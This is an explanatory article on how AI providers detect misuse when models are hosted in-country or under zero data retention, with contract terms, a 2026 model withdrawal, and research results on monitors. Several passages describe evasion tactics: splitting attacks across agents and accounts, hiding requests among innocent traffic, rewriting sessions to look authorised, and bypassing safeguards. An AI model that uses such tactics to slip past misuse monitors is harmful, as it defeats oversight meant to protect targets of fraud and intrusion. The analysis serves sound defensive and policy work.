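# Misuse monitoring when AI models are hosted in-country: data residency, zero data retention and national deployments

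## What in-country hosting and zero data retention mean

Misuse monitoring means finding people who use an AI model for purposes its provider prohibits, such as fraud or writing malware. Providers do much of it by examining prompts (what users send) and responses (what the model returns), often from stored copies. In-country hosting means storing those texts, running the model, or both, inside the customer's own country or region. Zero data retention (ZDR) is a contract under which the provider keeps no prompts or responses after answering, with stated exceptions. Governments and regulated businesses ask for both, often together, but in-country hosting restricts where the texts are stored or processed, while ZDR restricts whether the provider keeps them.

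A model's developer is the company that trained it, such as OpenAI for the GPT models behind ChatGPT or Anthropic for Claude. Its operator runs the computers on which it answers requests. Often one company does both, but the cases where the roles are split matter a lot for misuse monitoring.

### One prompt, followed from a ministry desk

Suppose an official at a ministry in Tokyo asks an AI assistant to summarise a draft contract. The ministry built the assistant on OpenAI's API, which lets the ministry's software send requests to a model on another organisation's machines. The ministry has signed no special terms.

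While the official types, only the ministry holds the text, and it stays in Japan. The ministry's software then encrypts the request and sends it to OpenAI, which here is both developer and operator. OpenAI's servers decrypt the text, check the ministry's account and pass the request to the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model. Without a regional contract, this last step, called inference, can happen in any country where OpenAI has capacity. OpenAI then sends the summary back to Tokyo.

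The ministry and OpenAI now each have both texts. By default, OpenAI keeps an abuse monitoring log for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it is needed to protect against harm. The log can contain the prompt, the response and the results from safety classifiers, which are automated systems that score text for signs of prohibited use. Some features also save content for the customer's benefit, such as stored conversations, which remain until the customer deletes them.

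Now suppose the ministry buys the same model from Microsoft. The steps stay the same, but Microsoft holds the text instead of OpenAI. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own data centres and tells customers that their prompts and responses are not available to OpenAI. If Microsoft's screening systems flag a pattern, its employees may read the relevant prompts, which are stored in the customer's chosen geography. For deployments in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), those employees also work there.

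### Four promises

A buyer who asks for "our data in our country" could want any of four things: that the provider stores content there, that the model runs there, that the provider keeps content only briefly or not at all, or that some group of people cannot read it.

Sellers use "data residency" to mean a promise about where data is stored. OpenAI's *Expanding data residency access to business customers worldwide* (2025) offered it in ten regions for content "at rest", meaning saved on disk. VentureBeat noted that, at the time, only customers who chose the United States could also control where inference took place. OpenAI has since extended that option to Europe and the United Arab Emirates. Japan, India, the United Kingdom and four other regions still get only local storage.

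The second promise, in-region processing, is also narrower than its name suggests. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* limits it to the work done on GPUs. Extracting text from an uploaded PDF, routing the request and logging users in may still happen abroad. Anthropic's *Data residency* calls the places of inference and storage "two independent settings", but on Anthropic's own API, customers can only choose whether inference runs in the United States or anywhere, and storage is in the United States.

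Retention is how long a provider keeps content. Zero data retention (ZDR) is the strictest retention policy. A related contract, modified abuse monitoring, keeps customer content out of the abuse monitoring log, but other product features may still store it. Who may read the content is a separate question, because a provider can store a text for a month and let only software examine it.

The Tokyo ministry could receive any one of these promises without the other three:

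- **Storage only.** A model in Virginia processes the prompt. The log then sits on a disk in Japan for 30 days, and a reviewer in California can open it.
- **Processing only.** The GPUs stand in Osaka, but the log goes to a disk in the United States, where staff can read it.
- **Short retention only.** The prompt crosses the Pacific, the model answers, and the provider keeps nothing.
- **Restricted reading only.** The provider keeps the prompt abroad for a month and scans it automatically, but no employee may open it.

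The first two are simplified, since sellers usually add other terms. The last two resemble contracts that OpenAI already uses. Under one of them, OpenAI keeps content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise.

Zero data retention (ZDR) mostly fulfills the fourth promise as well, because nobody can later read text that wasn't kept. But ZDR has exceptions. For example, OpenAI still scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected matches for manual review.

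### From the ordinary API to a disconnected machine

Vendors combine these promises into arrangements that run from full developer access to none.

| Arrangement | Who runs the model | Where | What reaches the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | The developer | Any country | All content, with a stored copy for a limited time |
| Regional storage | The developer | Storage in the region, inference possibly elsewhere | All content in transit; stored copies depend on the contract |
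| In-region processing | The developer | Storage and GPUs in the region | The same |
| Sovereign cloud with a local operator | A local company, often with a large cloud company's technology | The customer's country | What the operator agrees to pass on |
| Disconnected deployment | The customer or a local contractor | The customer's own site | Nothing while the model runs |

The first three rows differ less than their order implies. The developer's systems still handle every prompt after moving only a disk or a GPU to another country. In those rows, the developer sees less because of the contract that comes with the location. OpenAI, for example, sells residency outside the United States only to customers it has approved for special abuse-monitoring terms. It also charges 10% more for regional endpoints on its newer models, and Anthropic charges the same premium for keeping inference in the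 United States.

The larger change comes when another company operates the service. Microsoft's service for OpenAI models is one example, though it isn't a sovereign cloud. Customers who want Claude to run in Europe or Asia are in a similar position, since Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* lists Amazon's and Google's clouds as the ways to do this. Buyers still have to check the deployment type. Under Microsoft's "Global" option, stored data stays in the chosen geography, but the model may process prompts in any geography where Microsoft has deployed it.

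A sovereign cloud goes further by operating under local law, usually with a local company in charge. Thales, the French defence and technology group, has signed an agreement with Google Cloud to develop one for Germany, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks*. But vendors use the term loosely, for arrangements controlled by quite different parties.

The most isolated deployments have no cloud connection. *Microsoft Sovereign Cloud adds governance, productivity and support for large AI models* (Phillips, 2026) describes a system in which customers can run large models this way on their own hardware. The software that manages the machines also runs on the customer's premises, whereas in the connected version it runs in a Microsoft cloud region. Microsoft still supports deployments and updates, and offers the large models only to qualified customers.

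### Why governments want local control

The most ordinary reason for hosting in-country is data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts conditions on sending personal data out of the region, and keeping the data there is the simplest way to avoid disputes over those conditions. Other countries have been adding their own rules. ITPro's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella talks up sovereign cloud credentials* quotes Alistair Speirs, a Microsoft manager, who counted more than 1,000 policy initiatives in 69 countries, with a new regulation on AI, cybersecurity or privacy every four days. Microsoft sells products that meet this demand, so the count isn't neutral, but the growth in regulation is hardly in dispute. When OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Countries, its programme of partnerships with governments, it said in-country data centres would "support the sovereignty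 of a country's data".

Storing data locally does little to protect it from foreign legal access. The US CLOUD Act lets American authorities compel American companies to hand over data they hold, wherever it is stored. Hyperstack, a cloud vendor with an interest in the point, notes that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and the main US model providers all fall under the Act. A US order can therefore reach data in a Japanese or French data centre that one of them controls. Short retention offers more protection than local storage, because a company cannot hand over logs it does not have. Using an operator outside US jurisdiction also offers more protection than local storage.

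The third reason is the fear of losing the service. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) cites two precedents. In October 2019 Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela after a US executive order, and Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, has been without American digital services since the United States sanctioned him in 2025. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures, which it attributes to EU institutions, showing that the EU gets more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing from outside the bloc. Until the summer of 2026, being cut off from a leading AI model was hypothetical.

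### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive barring foreign nationals from both.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic in a private letter that it needed a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the models, including to any foreign person anywhere and to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The department also treated remote use through an API as a controlled release. This departed from its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which said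 that using software in the cloud was not an export if the user did not receive the technology itself. Commerce often sends such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

A report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities, prompted the directive. Anthropic objected that weaker public models could find the same flaws, but it complied. Because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the episode a misunderstanding.

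On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that access resumed on 1 July.

European politicians saw the affair as proof of an American "kill switch". Nolan reported that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said others can unplug infrastructure they control. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published a more sceptical analysis, which argued that the order applied to foreigners mainly because export control was the legal tool at hand, and that users in the United States and France alike lost the models. That seems right about the motive, but it offers little reassurance to a ministry planning for another order, whatever the motive.

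Local hosting would not have kept the models running under nearly every arrangement in the table. With regional storage and in-region processing, an American company still runs the service and has to obey the order. The licence requirement also covered re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, as well as remote use. Changing the operator would not have been enough either, since Anthropic also had to re-enable Fable 5 on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The French AI and Digital Council likewise concluded that having data and computing power on French soil would not prevent a switch-off, though it thought this might give France some leverage in negotiations with Washington.

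Nobody can remotely switch off a machine that has no outside connection, so a disconnected copy already on a ministry's own hardware would probably have kept answering, whatever the legal position of the people using it. But Anthropic restored Fable 5 only through hosted services. A ministry that wanted this protection would have needed a different model, most likely one whose weights (the trained numbers that make up the model) it could download and keep.

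The withdrawal gave governments a new reason to choose the more disconnected options in the table. The statement announcing the shutdown also showed what a developer may lose if they do. In it, Anthropic listed 30-day retention of customer data among Fable 5's defences, because stored data helps it research and stop attempts to get around the safeguards. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had raised a similar concern about sovereign clouds in February, when he called cyber resilience "a signals game" that depends on global intelligence, according to ITPro. A customer who wants content stored at home, processed at home, deleted immediately and closed to foreign access is asking for four separate restrictions, which may not hinder monitoring equally. Which of them, if any, prevents a monitor from detecting misuse?

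## How developers detect misuse, and what data each step needs

Developers look for misuse in stages, and the stages need different data. A classifier that blocks a request for a nerve-agent recipe needs the text for only seconds, while an investigator tracing a hacking campaign may need weeks of stored text. A limit on storage can therefore stop one stage without affecting another. Some stages can run on metadata, or facts about a request other than its text, such as the account, time, internet address and payment method.

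| Step | Input | How long the provider needs it | Would metadata do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time classification | The conversation in progress | Until the model finishes answering | No |
| Logging | Prompts, responses, classifier scores | As long as the later steps may call for them | Only for some later steps |
| Flagging | Scores over time for each customer | Days to weeks | Mostly, once a classifier has scored the text |
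| Linking sessions and accounts | Account details, plus text or something derived from it | As long as a campaign lasts | For networks of fake accounts, often; for a task split into harmless-looking parts, rarely |
| Human review | The flagged text and its surroundings | Until the review ends | No |
| Warning or ban | The decision and the account's identity | As long as the ban lasts | Yes, though an appeal may need the text |
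| Sharing findings | Addresses, domains, a description of the methods | Until the investigation ends | Partly |

These periods are what each step needs in order to work. Contracts often set different ones.

### From the first screening to the ban

Real-time classification begins before the user has seen the full answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system that Anthropic's researchers developed to stop people getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system checks every exchange with a linear probe, a simple calculation on the numbers that the model produces internally as it writes. This check needs very little computing power. Suspicious exchanges go to a second stage, which combines the probe with a separate AI classifier. In a trial, the system flagged 0.05% of real customer traffic. Testers spent more than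 1,700 hours attacking it, and none found a method that drew fully detailed answers to all eight test questions.

Context helps even at this stage. Anthropic's earlier system checked prompts and responses separately, and testers got past it with responses that could be understood only alongside the prompt. When the researchers scored each response together with its conversation, serious bypasses fell from 13 in 695,000 attempts to 2 in 226,000. That is roughly half the rate, though two cases are too few for a precise estimate.

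None of this requires storing data after the model answers, so it can work under ZDR. Hash-matching, one of the tools listed in OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), can also work under ZDR. It compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known material, and the provider has to keep only the list of known fingerprints. The linear probe, however, must run on the same machines as the model, which matters when another company operates those machines.

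The next step is the abuse monitoring log. It needs to keep the text as well as the scores, because a score covers only what the classifier's designers thought to look for. When investigators learn of a new tactic, they can search stored prompts for earlier uses of it, but they can't re-score deleted text. The retention period limits how far back they can look. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who used a stolen AI API key for about three weeks. A log with seven-day retention would have held no more than about a third of that activity at any one time.

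Flagging combines individual scores into a judgement about a customer. Microsoft considers how often harmful content appears in a customer's traffic, how severe it is and how the pattern changes over time. It also looks for signs of intent, such as repeated jailbreak attempts (efforts to bypass a model's safeguards). A provider could do much of this with only the category, severity and time of each piece of harmful content. A classifier would still need to read each prompt on arrival, but the provider could then delete it.

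Linking requests is harder, and the amount of text needed depends on what connects them. Payment details and internet addresses may show that one organisation has opened thousands of fake accounts, but when one person spreads a plan over several conversations, the connection is in what they asked. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* includes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which somebody asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access, or what security tools can detect, in another. Either question could come from the company's own security staff, and timestamps and addresses would not show that the two belong together.

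One reason Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives for its 30-day retention rule is that some attackers send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. A provider could probably recognise these near-copies from numerical summaries of the prompts, without keeping the wording. But the summaries are still derived from the customer's content, so a customer might object to the provider keeping them too.

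Human review usually comes late and covers little of the traffic. At Microsoft, an AI model normally checks flagged material first and stores nothing further. Employees review the material when the automated result is too uncertain or the automated system is unavailable. They use secured workstations and need a manager's approval for access. Anthropic limits review to a small approved group and records every access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Metadata is a poor substitute for the text, since a hired security tester and an intruder can produce the same pattern of traffic. The text must also be kept until the review, and Anthropic exempts flagged content from its normal deletion schedule.

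If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Severe or repeated abuse can lead to suspension. The customer may be a company with thousands of users, and only the company may know which user was responsible, so a warning can be more useful than a ban. To ban a customer, the provider needs little more than an account identifier. To recognise the same people when they return, it also has to keep records of how they paid and where they connected from.

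The last step is to tell others, because attackers often use several services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. After Anthropic found a network of fake dating apps that used Claude to chat with victims, it informed the other AI companies whose models the operators had used and gave Apple and Google details of the app publishers. The details Anthropic published about the network were mostly domains, internet addresses and app names. Security teams can act on such a list without seeing any prompts, although compiling it may require someone to read many of them.

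### What exposed real campaigns

Developers' threat reports offer some evidence of which steps matter in practice, but they are selective, since companies choose the cases and have good reason not to reveal all their methods. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists four sources of leads: the company's detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information. Only the first two necessarily depend on the company being able to see its own traffic.

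In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it suspected was state-sponsored, with about thirty targets around the world. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes how the attackers' software divided the work into small tasks that looked like routine defence, such as mapping a system or checking login details. The AI agent carried out roughly 80–90% of the intrusion, according to *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026). Anthropic identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions. This is the clearest public case for keeping content, because each session on its own looked like legitimate security work.

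Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a second state-linked campaign, labelled GTG-20006. Anthropic connects it to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operators targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. They also set up AI agents to check whether security products had detected their malware and, if so, to rebuild it.

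Anthropic doesn't disclose what first drew its attention to this group, or how many accounts the group used. It cites an operator's use of Russian, online handle, methods and choice of targets as grounds for the attribution. Its description of the group's plans and automated workflows is so detailed that investigators must have read a lot of content. Metadata might have led them to the accounts, but it would not have shown what the operators intended to steal.

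In the largest case by volume, Anthropic attributes a campaign of illicit distillation to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. Illicit distillation means training one model on another's answers without permission. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At its peak, the campaign ran at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from over 3,500 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 850 per account. That rate would be extraordinary for a person typing but not for a company's software, so volume alone would not have been enough to identify the misuse.

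Anthropic relied much more on metadata in this case. It looks for irregular activity and for accounts that connect through proxy services, which hide where a request comes from. One pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards as cover. When Anthropic banned that pool, the traffic moved to another. Content also helped, because the operators had attached a fixed instruction to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning. Anthropic also runs classifiers built to recognise this kind of extraction. It tries to trace accounts to the organisation behind them before acting, since banning them one at a time achieves little.

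A lead can also start outside the developer's systems. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a cluster of ChatGPT accounts. The accounts promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel whose operators had tried to hide their Russian origins. In October, OpenAI reported two further operations, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian one ran a fake research centre in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for.

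Influence operations may be easier to detect than hacking under strict retention limits, because they have to publish something, and public posts stay visible even if the developer deletes its own records. But matching a post to the account that generated it is much easier if the developer still has the model's response. Without the response, the developer could know about a campaign but be unable to find the accounts that generated its posts.

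None of this gives a detection rate. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, points out that Anthropic's September report has no overall figures for the misuse it finds. In separate research, Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, leaving out other banned accounts that lacked enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques. None of these reports includes the campaigns that nobody noticed, which are needed to show whether better linking helps.

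### One attacker among 100,000 users

A simple calculation shows why linking can matter so much. Suppose one user in 100,000 is an attacker who sends only ambiguous requests, which might include questions about remote-access software. Suppose also that attackers send each of these kinds of request 1.5 times as often as innocent users do. These numbers are illustrative, and real ones would vary from request to request.

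The odds that a user is an attacker start at 1 to 99,999. By Bayes' rule, each request multiplies those odds by 1.5, so after *n* linked requests they are 1.5ⁿ to 99,999.

| Linked requests | Odds multiplied by | Probability that the user is an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.0015% |
| 10 | 58 | 0.06% |
| 20 | 3,325 | 3.2% |
| 30 | 191,751 | 66% |

One request is very weak evidence of an attack, but thirty together make an attack more likely than not. If the attacker spreads those thirty requests evenly over three accounts that the provider cannot link, and each account has the same starting odds, the probability of an attack reaches only about 0.06% for each account. The provider then has no reason to look at any of them.

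Deletion can have the same effect. If the attacker sends one request a day and the provider deletes each request after ten days, the provider never has more than ten requests to combine, and the probability again rises no higher than 0.06%.

The multiplication assumes that, once it is known whether a user is an attacker, one of their requests does not help to predict the next. But real users' requests are related. A security engineer who asks one question about remote access will probably ask many more, because it is part of the job. Thirty questions from that engineer might contain only as much evidence as ten independent ones, in which case the true probability that the engineer is an attacker would be 0.06%. If all thirty were copies of the first, it would stay at 0.0015%. A monitor that assumed independence would still report 66%, and would wrongly flag many engineers.

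Dependence can also make the evidence stronger. In Houze's example, innocent users ask each question fairly often, but they may ask both about the same company much more rarely. Multiplying two separate scores would then understate the risk.

In the simple version of the example, the provider doesn't need to store any text. It could score each request on arrival, update one number for the account and delete the prompt. This works as long as each request contains some of the evidence on its own. If the evidence appears only when requests are read together, a monitor needs the earlier text, or something derived from it that preserves the relevant meaning. A provider that keeps only scores can therefore miss a careful attacker whose requests are suspicious only in combination, even if it catches persistent but clumsy ones.

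### Experiments with narrow and wide views

Several research groups have tested whether monitors perform better when they have access to more information. In most of these tests they did, though the size of the improvement varied widely.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on single conversations between a user and an AI agent. The conversations covered 582 harmful tasks, each split into harmless-looking steps, and 583 innocent ones, and an AI model wrote out what the agent did. With false alarms limited to 10% of the innocent conversations, a monitor that saw only the current message caught 78% of the harmful ones, and a monitor that saw everything so far caught 96%.

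The monitor that saw the full conversation timed its flags less well than the one that saw a single message. The researchers marked the period between the agent's first harmful act and the completion of the attacker's goal. Even with its threshold tuned for timing, the full-conversation monitor raised its first flag in that period in only 17% of harmful cases, against 33% for the single-message monitor. It usually flagged too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. When told to rate only the agent's latest action, with the same history in view, it reached 43% and still caught 94% of the harmful conversations overall. A monitor's timing therefore depends on what it is asked to judge as well as how much it sees. These figures come from monitors built on Gemma 4, the same model that wrote the conversations, so they may be too favourable.

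To detect misuse spread over separate conversations, the provider needs some kind of user history. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) simulated users with 10 to 400 past prompts. Their monitor kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and showed them together to an AI model. They measured AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for the collected ones with the larger of two models, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a smaller model trained for safety screening.

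The researchers acknowledge two weaknesses in that design. It assumes that the provider can trace all of a person's requests to one user. Attackers can also hide harmful requests among many innocent ones, a tactic that raised the false-alarm rate for every detector in the study.

In their 2026 paper, Brown and colleagues dropped the assumption of a single account. They first built an attack in which one AI model divided a hacking task among several agents, as if each agent were working for a different user. A standard monitor caught this only about a fifth as often as earlier kinds of attack. Their own monitor works in four steps:

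1. It gives each new request a suspicion score, as a standard monitor would.
2. It converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
3. It adds the request to a cluster of similar ones from any account, and keeps the most suspicious examples in each cluster.
4. When a request looks suspicious or its cluster has collected enough evidence, it passes the relevant examples to an AI model, which reads them together.

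The fourth step takes a lot of computation but rarely runs, so about 99% of traffic had almost no extra delay. The researchers mixed the attacks with ordinary traffic, at first with ten innocent conversations for each harmful one. The new monitor caught 81–87% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 2.4–3.1% of innocent conversations, while the standard monitor caught 75% and wrongly flagged 2.7%. With a hundred innocent conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 66% and the standard one 55%, both at a false-alarm rate of about 1.5%.

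An improvement of around ten percentage points is useful, but far smaller than the worked example might suggest. The example assumed perfect linking and independent evidence, which this monitor did not have. The researchers also found that the advantage shrank as the number of innocent conversations grew, and real traffic is likely to contain far more than a hundred of these for each harmful one.

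Six people who knew how the monitor worked spent two months trying to defeat it. Unexpectedly, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers kept reusing variants of the same prompt even after switching accounts. Attackers reuse prompts because it's convenient, but a monitor with no memory of earlier prompts can't detect this.

But more history is not always better. Azarafrooz built 26 attack scenarios, each spread over dozens of sessions, and compared three ways of reading them. An AI model then rewrote the most obviously suspicious sessions to make each look like authorised work, while keeping the details the attack needed.

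| What the monitor reads | Attacks caught before rewriting | Attacks caught after rewriting | False alarms on 14 difficult innocent scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 |
| The full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 |
| A ranked selection of 50 fragments | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 |

The full log fitted easily into the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), so the monitor missed attacks in text it had received. The volume of harmless material seems to have made them harder to detect. The study is small and uses one family of models, and the rewriting was aimed specifically at the monitor that read one session at a time, so the exact ranking may not hold. But the result is consistent with both of Brown's studies, which also suggest that a well-chosen selection can be enough. A provider might be able to delete most of what it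 receives if it can score everything on arrival and keep the suspicious remainder across sessions.

The false-alarm rates in these studies are a bigger obstacle. With the 2026 monitor's 66% detection rate and 1.5% false-alarm rate, screening one conversation from each of the 100,000 users in the earlier example would flag about 1,500 innocent people, with a two-in-three chance of also flagging the single attacker. No provider could ban people on that basis. It would have to investigate each alert, which requires a human or automated reviewer to read what the user wrote. If the provider has already deleted the text, it can only wait for the user to do something else.

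## What residency and retention contracts remove from the developer's view

To store data in a region outside the United States, an OpenAI customer must be approved for special abuse-monitoring terms and sign a Modified Retention amendment, according to OpenAI's API documentation. Most regions offer a choice between modified abuse monitoring and zero data retention (ZDR). Both keep prompts and responses out of the abuse monitoring log, so a customer who only wanted local storage also removes text that OpenAI's investigators would otherwise search.

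Data residency and zero data retention have been offered together from the start. When OpenAI opened a European region to API customers in February 2025, it handled their requests there with zero data retention, according to its *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025).

### What a regional contract changes

Suppose the ministry in Tokyo signs such a contract for Japan. It sends its requests to a Japanese address, and OpenAI promises to store content in Japan whenever a feature needs to save it. A batch job needs storage because the customer submits many requests for later processing. A simple request for a summary may not need any, in which case OpenAI would normally keep a lasting copy only in its abuse monitoring log, and the new terms remove that copy.

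OpenAI may still process and temporarily store the prompt in another country. The ministry's contract does little to restrict where the text is sent, but it greatly limits what a monitor can read a week later.

The conditions differ by region. In November 2026 OpenAI listed these:

| Region | Stores content there | Runs the model there | Monitoring terms the customer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | None |
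| Europe (EEA and Switzerland) | Yes | Yes | Modified abuse monitoring, ZDR, Private Retention or Safety Retention |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes, for a few models | Modified abuse monitoring or ZDR, plus a further approval |
| Australia, Canada, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom | Yes | No | Modified abuse monitoring or ZDR |

Europe is the exception, because a European customer can have regional storage and processing while on Private Retention or Safety Retention, both of which let OpenAI keep some customer content for monitoring. On a literal reading of the list, a customer in Japan or the United Kingdom would no longer qualify for its region if OpenAI moved it to either of those terms.

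OpenAI tells customers who want the Emirates region to contact its sales team about the further approval, and gives no criteria for it. Few models are available there. When in-country inference began in August, tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live* reported that GPT-5.2 was the only one. The API documentation now lists three, the newest from the GPT-5.6 family. OpenAI limits GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra to the American and European regions. Customers who want to send images in any region outside the United States need approval for an "enhanced" version of modified abuse monitoring or ZDR.

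ChatGPT Enterprise is different because chat history is part of the product. With residency switched on, OpenAI still stores conversations, uploaded files and saved memories, but in the chosen region.

OpenAI doesn't explain why its API ties location to monitoring. Cost may be one reason, since a monitoring log in each region would need its own storage, tools and perhaps reviewers.

### What still leaves the region

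Residency covers customer content, meaning what users put in and what the model returns. It doesn't cover what OpenAI calls system data, which the company may process and store anywhere:

- account information, and profiles of people who use the service directly
- usage statistics and analytics
- billing information
- support requests
- the schemas that customers write for structured outputs

For ChatGPT, OpenAI adds workspace names, user logins and logs without content.

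Much of this is the kind of evidence Anthropic used against the distillation campaign, so OpenAI can still look for similar networks of fake accounts under a residency contract.

OpenAI has less evidence when a customer builds its own product on the API. It holds profiles of the customer's staff who log in to OpenAI, but the public may reach the model only through the customer's software, so a thousand users can look like one account. Unless the customer passes on an identifier for each user, the metadata will identify only the customer.

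The list also includes schemas, which are templates that specify the fields a model's answer must contain, such as "invoice number" and "amount due". A schema can reveal the user's purpose even though it contains no prompt or response. One with fields for a target's name, its unpatched software and a suggested way to break in would interest an investigator, and data residency wouldn't stop OpenAI from storing it.

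Content can also leave the country. Extended prompt caching saves a model's intermediate work so that it can answer similar requests faster, and in the seven regions without in-region processing, it may require temporary storage abroad. If the customer connects the model to an outside tool, the tool owner's terms govern how the owner handles anything the model sends.

### Modified abuse monitoring and ZDR

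Zero data retention (ZDR) and modified abuse monitoring have the same effect on misuse detection, although ZDR sounds much stricter. OpenAI excludes customer content from the abuse monitoring log "in the same way" under both. They differ in what product features may save. Under ZDR, the main text endpoints treat every request as one that the customer doesn't want stored.

Some content can still be retained under ZDR. Features such as file uploads and stored conversations are not eligible for it and may keep content even when the customer has switched it on. On eligible endpoints, prompt caching can leave encrypted data on the GPU machines for up to 24 hours, and spoken answers stay for an hour so that a conversation can continue. OpenAI keeps this short-lived data to make the service work, and it would be of little use to someone investigating a month-old campaign.

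| Terms | What OpenAI may keep for monitoring | Whether its staff may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | Prompts, responses and classifier results, normally for up to 30 days | Yes |
| Modified abuse monitoring or ZDR | No customer content, except images that may show child sexual abuse | Only those images |
| Private Retention | Flagged content and a sample of requests, in encrypted logs | Only if the law requires it, apart from those images |
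| Safety Retention | Content that classifiers flag as a possible violation | Yes |

Real-time classification and account bans can continue under all of these terms. Under modified abuse monitoring and zero data retention, however, investigators have no stored text to search, and a reviewer who receives an alert cannot read the conversation that triggered it.

It is less clear whether OpenAI can still flag accounts by score. Its description of the ordinary log separates customer content from "metadata derived from that customer content, such as classifier outputs", and the restricted terms exclude only the content. That wording may allow OpenAI to keep a running score for each account after deleting the text.

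### How OpenAI can override the terms

OpenAI has kept three ways around these restrictions.

Under Private Retention, OpenAI can declare a model ineligible for ZDR or modified abuse monitoring for a particular customer. It then stores content in encrypted logs that its automated systems can examine. Under a related option, Private Safety Processing with ZDR, the customer controls the storage. Safety Retention uses the same mechanism as Private Retention for a narrower purpose but gives OpenAI more access. OpenAI may invoke it if reasonably necessary "to investigate or prevent severe risk activity", and its staff may then read content that the classifiers flag. Unflagged content stays under the previous terms.

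OpenAI must give the customer written notice before using either clause. This seems harmless when the customer is a bank and the attacker has stolen an employee's login, but a customer that is itself the attacker could leave before the clause takes effect. Both clauses also apply to named models, so a customer could apparently keep its original terms by switching to a model that OpenAI hasn't restricted.

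Neither clause can recover deleted text. Suppose OpenAI learns in June that someone has been using a customer's service to write malware since April. It can begin keeping flagged content in June, but the prompts from April and May are gone. Without a content log, the initial suspicion also has to come from the real-time classifiers, account data or somebody outside the company.

The exception for suspected child sexual abuse images applies automatically, even under Private Retention, and without notice to the customer. It mainly reduces privacy for people whose innocent pictures the classifier misjudges, since a stranger may look at those pictures despite a contract that otherwise rules this out. But the scan shows that a provider can examine everything and store almost nothing, at least when one item is enough to establish the abuse.

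### What the customer becomes responsible for

OpenAI makes customers on modified abuse monitoring or zero data retention responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies and for meeting any legal requirements on moderation and reporting.

How much this achieves depends on the customer. A ministry knows its officials by name, can discipline them and can keep its own logs. A small company with a public app has the same duty, but it may know its users only by email address, and may have chosen ZDR because it didn't want anyone, itself included, to hold their conversations.

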